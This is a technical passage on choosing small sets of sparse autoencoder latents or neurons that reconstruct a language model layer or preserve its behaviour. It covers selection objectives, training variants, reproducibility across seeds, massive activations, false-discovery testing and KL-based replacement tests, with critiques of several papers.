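Let $A$ be the activation matrix with the SAE's constant $b$ subtracted from every row. Let $Z$ be the matrix of latent activations, with one row per input and one column per latent. Let $D$ be the matrix whose row $j$ is the direction $d_j$ of latent $j$. The full SAE reconstructs $A$ as $ZD$. For a set $S$ of latents, $Z_S$ contains the columns of $Z$ for those latents, and $D_S$ contains the matching rows of $D$.

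We might want latents whose activations predict all the other latents:

$$\min_{S,\,T} \|Z - Z_S T\|_F^2.$$

Selecting latents is the same column subset selection problem as selecting neurons, so the same algorithms apply. But a good set may have to be very large, because sparse columns tend to predict each other poorly. If two latents each have an activation of 1 on 0.44% of tokens, but never on the same token, either one explains only 0.002% of the other's variance. If they activate independently, it explains none. A small set can work only if many latents activate together.

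Alternatively, we might want latents whose activations predict the layer, and fit a new decoder $M$ for them:

$$\min_{S,\,M} \|A - Z_S M\|_F^2.$$

For a fixed set of latents, fitting the decoder is again a least-squares problem. Greedy forward selection still works, with the layer's columns as the targets and the latents as the candidates. Any set that predicts all the latents perfectly also reconstructs the layer as well as the full SAE, because $Z = Z_S T$ implies $ZD = Z_S(TD)$, and we can use $TD$ as the new decoder. The reverse doesn't hold, because two latents that always activate equally and have opposite directions cancel in the layer. We can ignore them when predicting the layer, but not when predicting the latents.

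Finally, we can keep the SAE exactly as it is and delete every latent outside $S$:

$$\min_{S} \|A - Z_S D_S\|_F^2.$$

Here we choose only $S$. The error is at least as large as with a refitted decoder, since $D_S$ is one of the decoders that least squares could have chosen, and it can be far larger. Take two latents with directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), both with an activation of 5 on some input. Their contributions add up to (2.8, 0), because the second coordinates cancel. If that is the true activation, keeping neither latent leaves a squared error of 7.84, while keeping one gives (1.4, 4.8) and a squared error of 25. With a refitted decoder, one latent is enough if the two always activate equally, because we can change its direction to (0.56, 0).

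So a larger set can be worse when we keep the SAE's own coefficients, which never happens with least squares. Forward selection would fail on this pair, because adding either latent alone raises the error. If the full SAE is exact, the error from dropping a set $R$ of latents is

$$\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in R} (z_i \cdot z_j)(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where $z_j$ is latent $j$'s column of activations. Two latents interact only if they activate on some of the same inputs and their directions aren't perpendicular. SAE training usually gives every direction a length of 1, so dropping latent $j$ alone costs $\|z_j\|^2$.

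Researchers often ignore interactions between latents and score each one separately. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a network that imitates fluid-flow simulations, gives every latent a relevance score and keeps the $K$ highest. This is a reasonable way to find latents to inspect, but it can select several that carry the same information.

### Choosing a pool for each batch

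SAE training already involves selection. In a TopK SAE, the encoder gives every latent a value and keeps only the $K$ largest on each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the $BK$ largest values in a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs get more than $K$ latents and others fewer. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the values are 9, 8, 7 and 1 on one token and 3, 2, 1 and 0 on another. TopK keeps 9, 8, 3 and 2, while BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 3. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did at every sparsity tested.

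After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so an input's latents no longer depend on which other inputs are in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Neither method picks a fixed set of columns.

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, add a step that does select columns. They worry that BatchTopK favours latents with rare but very large activations over latents that are moderately active on many tokens, and they call this an "activation lottery". Their method, Sampled-SAE, processes each training batch as follows:

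1. Compute the encoder's value for every latent on every token in the batch.
2. Give each latent one score, based on its whole column of values.
3. Put the $K\ell$ latents with the highest scores in a candidate pool and set all the others to zero.
4. Run BatchTopK on the pool, then reconstruct and train as usual.

The setting $\ell$ controls the size of the pool. If the pool contains the whole dictionary, the method is plain BatchTopK. At $\ell = 1$, the pool has only $K$ latents. BatchTopK can keep an average of $K$ per token, so it removes none of them, and every token in the batch draws on the same $K$ latents. This is very close to column subset selection with the SAE's own coefficients, except that the chosen set can change from batch to batch and the dictionary adapts to the selection during training.

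Oozeer and colleagues try four scores, but two of their descriptions don't match their formulas. They use the length of a latent's column, $\|z_j\|$, to reward consistency, and say that a latent with an activation of 10 on half the tokens scores higher than one with 100 on 5% of them. But in a batch of 100 tokens, the squared lengths are 5,000 for the steady latent and 50,000 for the rare one, so the rare latent scores higher. Counting the tokens on which each latent is active would favour the steady latent.

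Scoring latents by length or by squared length must give the same pool for the same activations, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order and the small constant that Oozeer and colleagues add is the same for every latent. The squared length is supposed to behave differently because it is more sensitive to large activations, but any difference in the results must come from something else, such as chance in training.

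The entropy score measures how evenly a latent spreads its activation over the batch. The paper describes it as a way to find specialised latents, which have low entropy, but the method as written keeps the latents with the highest scores. A latent that is equally active on 50 tokens has an entropy of $\log 50$, or 3.9, and one equally active on five tokens has 1.6. Entropy is therefore the score that favours steady latents, unless the code reverses the order. The remaining option is a random pool, which serves as a baseline.

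All of these scores treat the latents separately, so two latents with nearly identical activations can both enter the pool. Pivoted QR also starts with the longest column, but its subtraction step keeps it from picking both. Oozeer and colleagues suggest leverage scores as future work, but ranking by leverage can also admit near-duplicates.

They trained on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 25 million tokens of text. One of their tests, sparse probing, checks whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. The table gives the accuracy for different numbers of latents and, in the last row, the share of the layer's variance left unexplained.

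| Latents in the classifier | Length score, $\ell = 5$ | Entropy, $\ell = 3$ | Random pool, $\ell = 4$ | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 72.8% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 81.8% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| Variance unexplained | 4.7% | 30.8% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

The length score beat BatchTopK with one and five latents, tied with two and lost with ten. Its reconstruction error was nearly twice as large. The pool sizes differ between columns, so the table doesn't show which score is best for a given size.

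Restricting the pool by length also reduced absorption, in which a latent for a general property, such as words that begin with L, stays inactive on "lion" because that word has its own latent. It also produced two to three times as many latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls dense. Oozeer and colleagues take this increase as support for their account of the lottery, but a small pool makes dense latents likely whatever the score rewards. With $\ell = 5$, an average of $K$ latents per token must be active from a pool of $5K$, so each pooled latent is active on about a fifth of the tokens in the batch. If mostly the same latents enter the pool for each batch, they will be dense overall.

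A more direct test would use data with known features, some rare and strong, others frequent and weak. Oozeer and colleagues built such a dataset, with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, but Sampled-SAE trained so badly that they postponed the comparison. They also found no evidence that the denser latents are easier to interpret. It is still unclear whether the lottery is a real problem or whether these scores correct it.

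### Choosing again for every input

Matching pursuit is an older algorithm from signal processing that accounts for overlap between directions. It starts with the activation vector $x$, minus the constant, as its remainder $r$. It picks the direction with the largest dot product with $r$, gives that latent the activation $d_j \cdot r$, and updates the remainder:

$$r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j.$$

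Then it repeats these steps with the new remainder. Each round lowers the squared error by $(d_j \cdot r)^2$, so the reconstruction can't get worse. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, an SAE that uses this procedure in its encoder and trains the directions along with it.

Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the activation vector is (4, 1, 2). The dot products are 4, 4.12 and 2. An encoder that scores all three at once in this way and keeps the top two picks the first two directions, which are nearly the same. Whatever coefficients it uses, it misses the third coordinate, for an error of at least 4. Matching pursuit picks the second direction and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0.04, −0.15, 2). It then picks the third direction, and the remaining error is only 0.03. (A trained TopK encoder can learn weights that differ from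 its decoder directions, so it may avoid some of these mistakes.)

This uses the same greedy idea as pivoted QR, but for a single input. Each remainder is perpendicular to the direction just picked, though not necessarily to the earlier ones. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the coefficients at every step, so the remainder is perpendicular to every direction picked so far.

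*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared MP-SAE with four standard designs on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than the others at every sparsity tested. With ten active latents per image, it also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its dictionary was more redundant than theirs, but the latents it used for any one image overlapped less. A redundant dictionary does little harm if the encoder can avoid using near-duplicates together.

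Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the encoder has picked the right latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with known features and adjustable overlap between their directions. As the overlap increased, most SAEs explained less of the variance. MP-SAE explained more, yet it recovered the true features less well, probably because its more flexible encoder can use the overlap to reduce the error without finding the features that produced the data.

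As with any SAE, using few latents on each input doesn't give us one small set for the whole layer. To find one, we still have to solve one of the three problems above on the activations the encoder produces.

### Would another training run give the same latents?

Neurons are already part of the model, but SAE latents come from a separate training run that starts from random weights, so another run might produce different candidates. Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how different in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed for the initial weights.

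They then matched each latent in one SAE to a single partner in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1), once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, but only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

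New latents keep appearing even after several SAEs have been trained. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were quite interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. A set selected from a single dictionary can therefore omit an interpretable latent because that training run didn't produce it.

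Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, as in Bricken and colleagues' work, were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

To study which latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent, the probability that another run contains a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model, type of layer and dictionary size differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions.

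To see how much the stable and unstable latents each contribute, they deleted latents from each group and kept the SAE's coefficients for the rest (the third selection problem above). They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). Deleting the unstable latents still barely changed the variance explained, while deleting the stable ones lowered it substantially. A set chosen for reconstruction should therefore consist mostly of latents that would appear again in another run.

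The directions of the unstable latents occupy a smaller part of the space than those of the stable ones, and roughly the same part in every run, so the unstable latents are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. A few directions can divide a plane in many ways, and different seeds led to different divisions. Interchangeable neurons showed the same pattern, with the span of the chosen set more stable than its members.

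Stability also depends on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type of autoencoder explains the least variance, but JumpReLU comes close to TopK's reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents. More training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

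Latents can also be selected from several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method selects for reproducibility rather than reconstruction and seems to lose little of either, but it requires training several SAEs first.

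Restricting the candidates to a pool during training did not make the latents more consistent across seeds. When Oozeer and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, the average best similarity between latents was 0.28 for BatchTopK and 0.16 to 0.18 for the Sampled-SAE variants. All these values are low, perhaps partly because the models were trained on only 25 million tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained for the same number of steps on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but many latents were still different. The table shows the percentage of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

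| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even these percentages may overestimate what an independent run would find. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights. Different seeds would probably lower the overlap further.

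They also prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will eventually find the same latents as one trained on all of it, under four conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem have the same directions, apart from their order. The artificial features in a plane suggest that this condition can fail, in which case even unlimited data won't make the runs agree. Low reconstruction error on held-out text is therefore not enough to show that the latents are reproducible.

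### When one direction dominates

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the most important latents in several models were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones, the opposite of what we would expect if stable latents did most of the reconstruction. They ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted the next token after they set the latent to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

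The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, usually on a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal direction. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction well, but it can do so with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. In the pair with directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), the second components cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations, so nothing in its training favours the single latent.

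Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the latents in use, and almost none recurred in another run. Setting a tile to zero leaves the other tiles' sideways parts uncancelled, which can do more harm than losing its share of the main direction. Removing only the sideways part of each of the top 50 latents caused 88% to 100% of the damage. A latent can therefore rank high because it balances other latents, not because the model relies on whatever it responds to.

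This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' result, because they deleted random samples from large groups of latents, and only a small fraction of such a sample would be tiles. Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more reproducible, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. The failure is at the very top of the ranking, where people look when they want a small set.

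The share of variance explained is misleading for the same reason. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the first direction. The SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so

$$\text{share unexplained outside it} \approx \frac{\text{total share unexplained}}{1 - w}.$$

In GPT-2, $w$ is 97%, so the error on the other tokens is about 33 times the reported error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance on the other tokens unexplained. Selection scores based on squared activation or squared error have the same problem, since a latent that is active on the massive tokens can score highly even if it is nearly useless elsewhere.

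One of several remedies is a penalty on the sum of the activations, which Delisle and Tan added to a TopK SAE on GPT-2. The penalty discourages partly aligned latents because they need larger activations to reconstruct the main direction. The share of the top 50 latents found in another run rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

They also removed the first direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the overlap in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error outside the first direction fell. For an already trained SAE, the simplest fix is to exclude latents that align with the first direction from the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of latents, and at least 77.5% of the new top 50 recurred.

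The corrected ranking was also somewhat more useful for changing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from the top 50 and changed their activations to try to switch the model between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the aligned latents excluded, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

The problem doesn't affect every layer or model. In the two Gemma models, the first direction accounts for 70% to 78% of the variance, and the top latents were already reproducible. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it accounts for only 11%, and 96% of the top 50 recurred without correction. The result also depends on how a latent is removed. When Delisle and Tan replaced active values in GPT-2 with other nonzero values from the same latent, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 recurred even with the ordinary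 SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, 27.5% recurred with the same change. It is worth checking how much of the variance the first direction accounts for before selecting latents, and reporting the error with that direction removed.

### Testing for false selections

Researchers often select latents to predict a label, such as whether a review is positive, rather than to reconstruct the layer. *ESSI* (2026) searches for visual concepts in SAEs. For each concept, it ranks the latents and keeps the shortest list, of at most 64, whose classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy achieved with all the latents.

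With thousands of candidates, some will match the label by chance. If 32,768 latents had no relation to a label and we tested each at the usual 5% level, we would expect about 1,600 apparent discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. The idea is to give every latent an artificial copy, the knockoff, that has the same relationships with the other latents but that we generate without looking at the labels. We then fit one classifier to all the latents and copies together and compute

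$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight on its copy. If the latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many at or above $t$ are false selections. For a target rate $q$, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

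$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

and selects every latent with $W_j \geq t$. On average, at most a fraction $q$ of the selected latents should be false.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He first kept the 512 latents, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, because the ratio had to stay below 0.1.

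The guarantee depends on how closely the copies match the latents. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but real latent activations are never negative and mostly zero. The copies match the correlations between latents but not the shape of their distributions, so the 10% rate is approximate at best. Filtering by average activation also left more than 98% of the latents untested, including any informative latents that rarely activate.

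The 383 latents that failed the test may still carry signal about sentiment, although the paper concludes that they don't. Some may have effects too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. Others may have failed because they are redundant, since knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond all the other candidates. If two latents are exact duplicates, neither adds anything to the other, and both count as false even if they track sentiment perfectly. Near-duplicates also weaken the test, because Enkhbayar's procedure then has to generate copies almost identical to the originals.

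Knockoffs are better suited to finding latents related to a label than to finding a set that reconstructs a layer. The SAE's reconstruction is a sum over all its active latents, so almost every latent contributes something, and few selections would count as false discoveries. A latent that passes the test may also be absent from an SAE trained with a different seed, so the test doesn't replace a comparison across seeds.

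## Does a set that reconstructs the layer also preserve what the model does?

A selected set can explain nearly all of a layer's variance and still badly distort the model's output. This happens because reconstruction error counts every unit of squared error equally, while the rest of the network multiplies some parts of the activation by large weights and others by small ones.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that vary independently. Neuron 1 has a variance of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Neuron 2 has a variance of only 0.01, but its outgoing weight is 20. Dropping neuron 1 adds a squared error of 1 to what the next layer receives, and dropping neuron 2 adds $0.01 \times 20^2 = 4$. If we can keep only one, minimising the layer's reconstruction error means keeping neuron 1, which explains 99% of the layer's variance but only 20% of the variance in the next layer's input.

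### Weighting errors by the next layer's weights

To select neurons for their effect on the next layer, whose weight matrix is $W$, we minimise the error that reaches it:

$$\|(A - A_S T)W\|_F^2.$$

For a fixed set of neurons, the best outgoing weights are still the folded weights, $TW$, so only the choice of neurons changes. In forward selection, for example, the candidates are still the columns of $A$, but the targets are now the columns of $AW$.

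The two criteria agree when the reconstruction is nearly perfect. If $g$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any direction, the error in the next layer's input is at most $g^2$ times the reconstruction error. When $g = 20$, this bound is 400 times the reconstruction error, so explaining 99% of the variance may not be enough to preserve what the model does.

A poor reconstruction can also be harmless. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix after the neurons turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs, so the activations can change in at least 10,240 independent directions without affecting the MLP's output. Reconstruction error still penalises mistakes in those directions, and a selection algorithm may use part of its budget to avoid them.

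### Spectral pruning

Suzuki, Abe and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Pruning*, combine the two criteria. Apart from scaling, they choose the set that minimises

$$\theta\,\|A - A_S T\|_F^2 + (1 - \theta)\,\|(A - A_S T)W\|_F^2,$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients. With $\theta = 1$ this is column subset selection with a penalty, and with $\theta = 0$ only the error in the next layer's input counts. In the two-neuron example, dropping neuron 1 costs 1 for any $\theta$, while dropping neuron 2 costs $4 - 3.99\theta$. We should therefore keep neuron 2 unless $\theta$ is above about 0.75. The balance depends on the scale of $W$, because doubling the outgoing weights quadruples the second term, so the theory behind the method rescales $W$ first.

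The pruned network uses one set for the whole layer on every input. Suzuki and colleagues build this set by forward selection, which they justify by saying the objective is submodular. But explained activation is not submodular in general, and adding a small enough penalty doesn't make it submodular, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

They also estimate how many neurons a layer needs. If $\mu_j$ is the layer's $j$-th eigenvalue (the average squared activation along a principal direction), the "degrees of freedom" are

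$$N(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda},$$

which roughly counts the directions with eigenvalues above $\lambda$. A second version includes $W$ and measures the dimension of what the next layer receives. It can be much smaller than the first if the activations and $W$ both have only a few strong directions. The guarantee on the network's error requires at least $5N \log(80N)$ neurons, or about 4,500 for $N = 100$, so it is too loose to tell us what size to use in practice.

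For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest near $\theta = 0.3$ at every level of compression, so the mixture did better than either criterion alone. The choice of $\theta$ mattered little when the network kept most of its parameters. The best value being intermediate fits the paper's bound, in which the factor that carries errors through the network is smallest for some intermediate $\theta$. However, the result covers only one network and one set of small images. Accuracy was also measured on the test images, so we can't use the same images to confirm that 0.3 is the best value.

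On ImageNet, Suzuki and colleagues cut a ResNet-50 from 25.6 to 12.4 million parameters. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, its accuracy was 72.99%, compared with 72.89% for the original and 71.01% for an earlier pruning method at the same size. When they removed only a fifth of the parameters from another ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.1% before fine-tuning and recovered to 74.0% afterward. All these runs used $\theta = 0.5$, so they show that the method works but not how much the mixing contributed.

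### What a fixed weight matrix misses

Even the weighted error measures only how much the next layer's input changes, and a large change there can have less effect than a small one. If a ReLU neuron in that layer receives a sum of −5, an error of 3 leaves its activation at zero, while an error of 0.2 changes the activation of a neuron whose sum was 0.1. Some errors also have no effect at the final step of a language model, since adding 10 to the score of every word leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

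We can extend the linear approach by replacing $W$ with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the layer affect the output. But the Jacobian differs from input to input, so no single matrix can replace $W$ for all inputs. It is also accurate only for small changes, and setting a neuron to zero is often a large change.

Shilov and colleagues have evidence on how much this matters. Their search for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B begins by ranking the neurons on each prompt, and they tried several ways to do the ranking. They then counted the prompts that the resulting groups explained:

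| Score for ranking neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Size of the activation | 2.72% |
| Size of the activation times length of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Size of the activation times the gradient | 9.94% |

The gradient here is of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. Including the outgoing weights made almost no difference, although doing so is the closest single-neuron equivalent of the weighted error above. Randomly shuffling neurons between the best groups, within each layer, gave 2.91%, slightly better than either score that ignores the gradient. In this test, a neuron's importance depended on how the later layers responded to its output rather than on how large that output was.

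The test favours scores based on predictions, because a prompt counts as explained only if the group controls the prediction. Control over the prediction is also what we care about here. But the scores rank neurons separately on each prompt, so we can't infer from the result how much gradients would help choose one set for all inputs.

### Testing a replacement by loss or by KL divergence

We can avoid these approximations by running the whole model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. One version of this replacement test measures the change in cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token:

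$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}.$$

Researchers often rescale this by the damage from setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{Recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

The rescaled score can make a bad replacement look good. If zeroing the layer raises the loss by 7, a replacement that raises it by 0.1 scores 98.6%, even though it increases perplexity by about 10%.

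The other version compares all the next-token probabilities using KL divergence. Suppose the original model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the actual next word. A replacement that gives 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 has the same loss, but its KL divergence is 0.38 because the probabilities of the other two words have changed. A replacement that gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a lower loss than the original, 0.22 instead of 0.69, but its KL divergence is 0.23.

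On text sampled from the model itself, the expected change in loss equals the KL divergence, so a replacement can't improve the loss on average. On text written by people, a replacement can improve the loss because the model's probabilities aren't the best possible ones. KL divergence is therefore the better test of whether a replacement preserves what the model does, and loss is the better test of whether it predicts well.

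### A reconstruction that predicts better than the original

The two tests disagree sharply in the results of Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*. An ordinary SAE learns from one layer, chosen in advance. ScopeSAE instead picks a layer of the residual stream for each token and trains a single dictionary on all the chosen vectors. The score for layer $l$ is the dot product

$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h_l,$$

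where $h_l$ is the residual stream at that layer. This estimates how much the log-probability would fall if we set $h_l$ to zero. The method takes the layer with the highest score. (It first standardises each token's scores across layers, to offset differences in gradient size, but this can't change which layer comes first.)

Zeng and colleagues trained ScopeSAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11 and with RouteSAE, which learns to choose a layer for each token but is trained only for reconstruction. They also retrained ScopeSAE's decoder with a KL penalty while keeping its encoder fixed.

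| Method | Change in loss | KL divergence | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | +0.10 | 109 | 0.13 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.17 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.24 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder retrained with KL | +0.07 | 98 | not given |

ScopeSAE has the lowest loss, lower even than the intact model's, but also the highest KL divergence and reconstruction error. The KL figures are presumably sums over many tokens. ScopeSAE's advantage in loss disappeared once retraining pulled its predictions back towards the original model's.

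The method uses the actual next token to choose the layer, which is an obvious concern, but the change in loss was practically the same (−0.206) when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead. The method still has to run the original model and compute gradients before it can choose a layer, so it can help analyze the model but can't replace it. The reported losses also imply that the intact model had a perplexity of about 53 on the test text, which is rather poor and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

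To explain the effect, they split the residual (what the SAE fails to reconstruct) into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.11, and adding the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. They conclude that the SAE predicts better because it suppresses parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction.

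The experiment supports the claim that removing the perpendicular part lowers the loss, but calling that part irrelevant is misleading because it raises the loss by 0.33. Perpendicular changes have no effect only when they are very small, and this one is large enough for the network's curvature to matter. The same problem affects any selection method that uses the gradient to decide what is unimportant enough to discard.

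Zeng and colleagues also argue that the high KL divergence isn't a sign of damage, because a sharper prediction must differ from the original. Sharpening accounts for some of the divergence, but probabilities can also shift among the wrong words without affecting the loss, as in the three-word example. We can't tell from their averages how much of the 495 comes from each source. Either way, ScopeSAE changes the model's behaviour more than the TopK SAE does.

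### Pruned neurons against transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compare transcoders with a much simpler replacement that uses the model's own neurons. They treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because a gated neuron responds to a different input direction in each case. For each token, they keep the $k$ largest activations in the layer, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. They then compute the layer's output from the remaining activations using the original output weights.

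Without further changes, this works badly in Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer. The KL divergence is high, and the fraction of variance unexplained is above 1, meaning the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the normalisation step after each MLP in this model is probably the reason, so they add a linear map after the pruned MLP and train it for 10,000 steps on a combination of reconstruction error and KL divergence.

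With this correction, the pruned neurons have a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still leave more variance unexplained. This holds across the models they tested. A further correction, which adds a linear function of the layer's input, makes the neurons reconstruct the layer better than the transcoders do, but barely changes the KL divergence. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

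The comparison isn't quite fair to the transcoders, because the correction for the neurons is trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons score better, and the transcoders get no such correction. ScopeSAE's KL divergence fell by four fifths when its decoder was trained on KL, so similar training might help transcoders a lot. The results do show that a small number of neurons per token contains enough information for a fairly faithful replacement, because the linear map has no other input.

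Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobian of the original MLP and that of its replacement, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the correction. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that closely match a single neuron, with a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions, scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored 0.05. In the later layers, pruned neurons without any correction did at least as well as the full transcoder.

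The neuron-like latents are a minority of the dictionary but account for much of its activity. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of latents and 63.8% of activations at a looser threshold of 0.6. They also recur more reliably across random seeds. When two transcoders of about 128,000 latents differed only in their seed, about 16,500 latents had a close match in the other run, and 11,100 of those were neuron-like. Much of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in learned dictionaries may therefore be in latents with no counterpart among the model's neurons.

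The Jacobian describes only small changes, so the other latents may still matter when we remove or amplify something. Neurons also do less well on another measure, the replacement score of attribution graphs. These graphs trace influence from the input through the selected units to the output, and the score estimates how much of that influence passes through those units instead of through the unexplained error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, though TopK transcoders did not.

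Transcoders also have latents for some concepts that no single neuron represents cleanly. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair. The text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such features or the transcoder creates them because they help with reconstruction.

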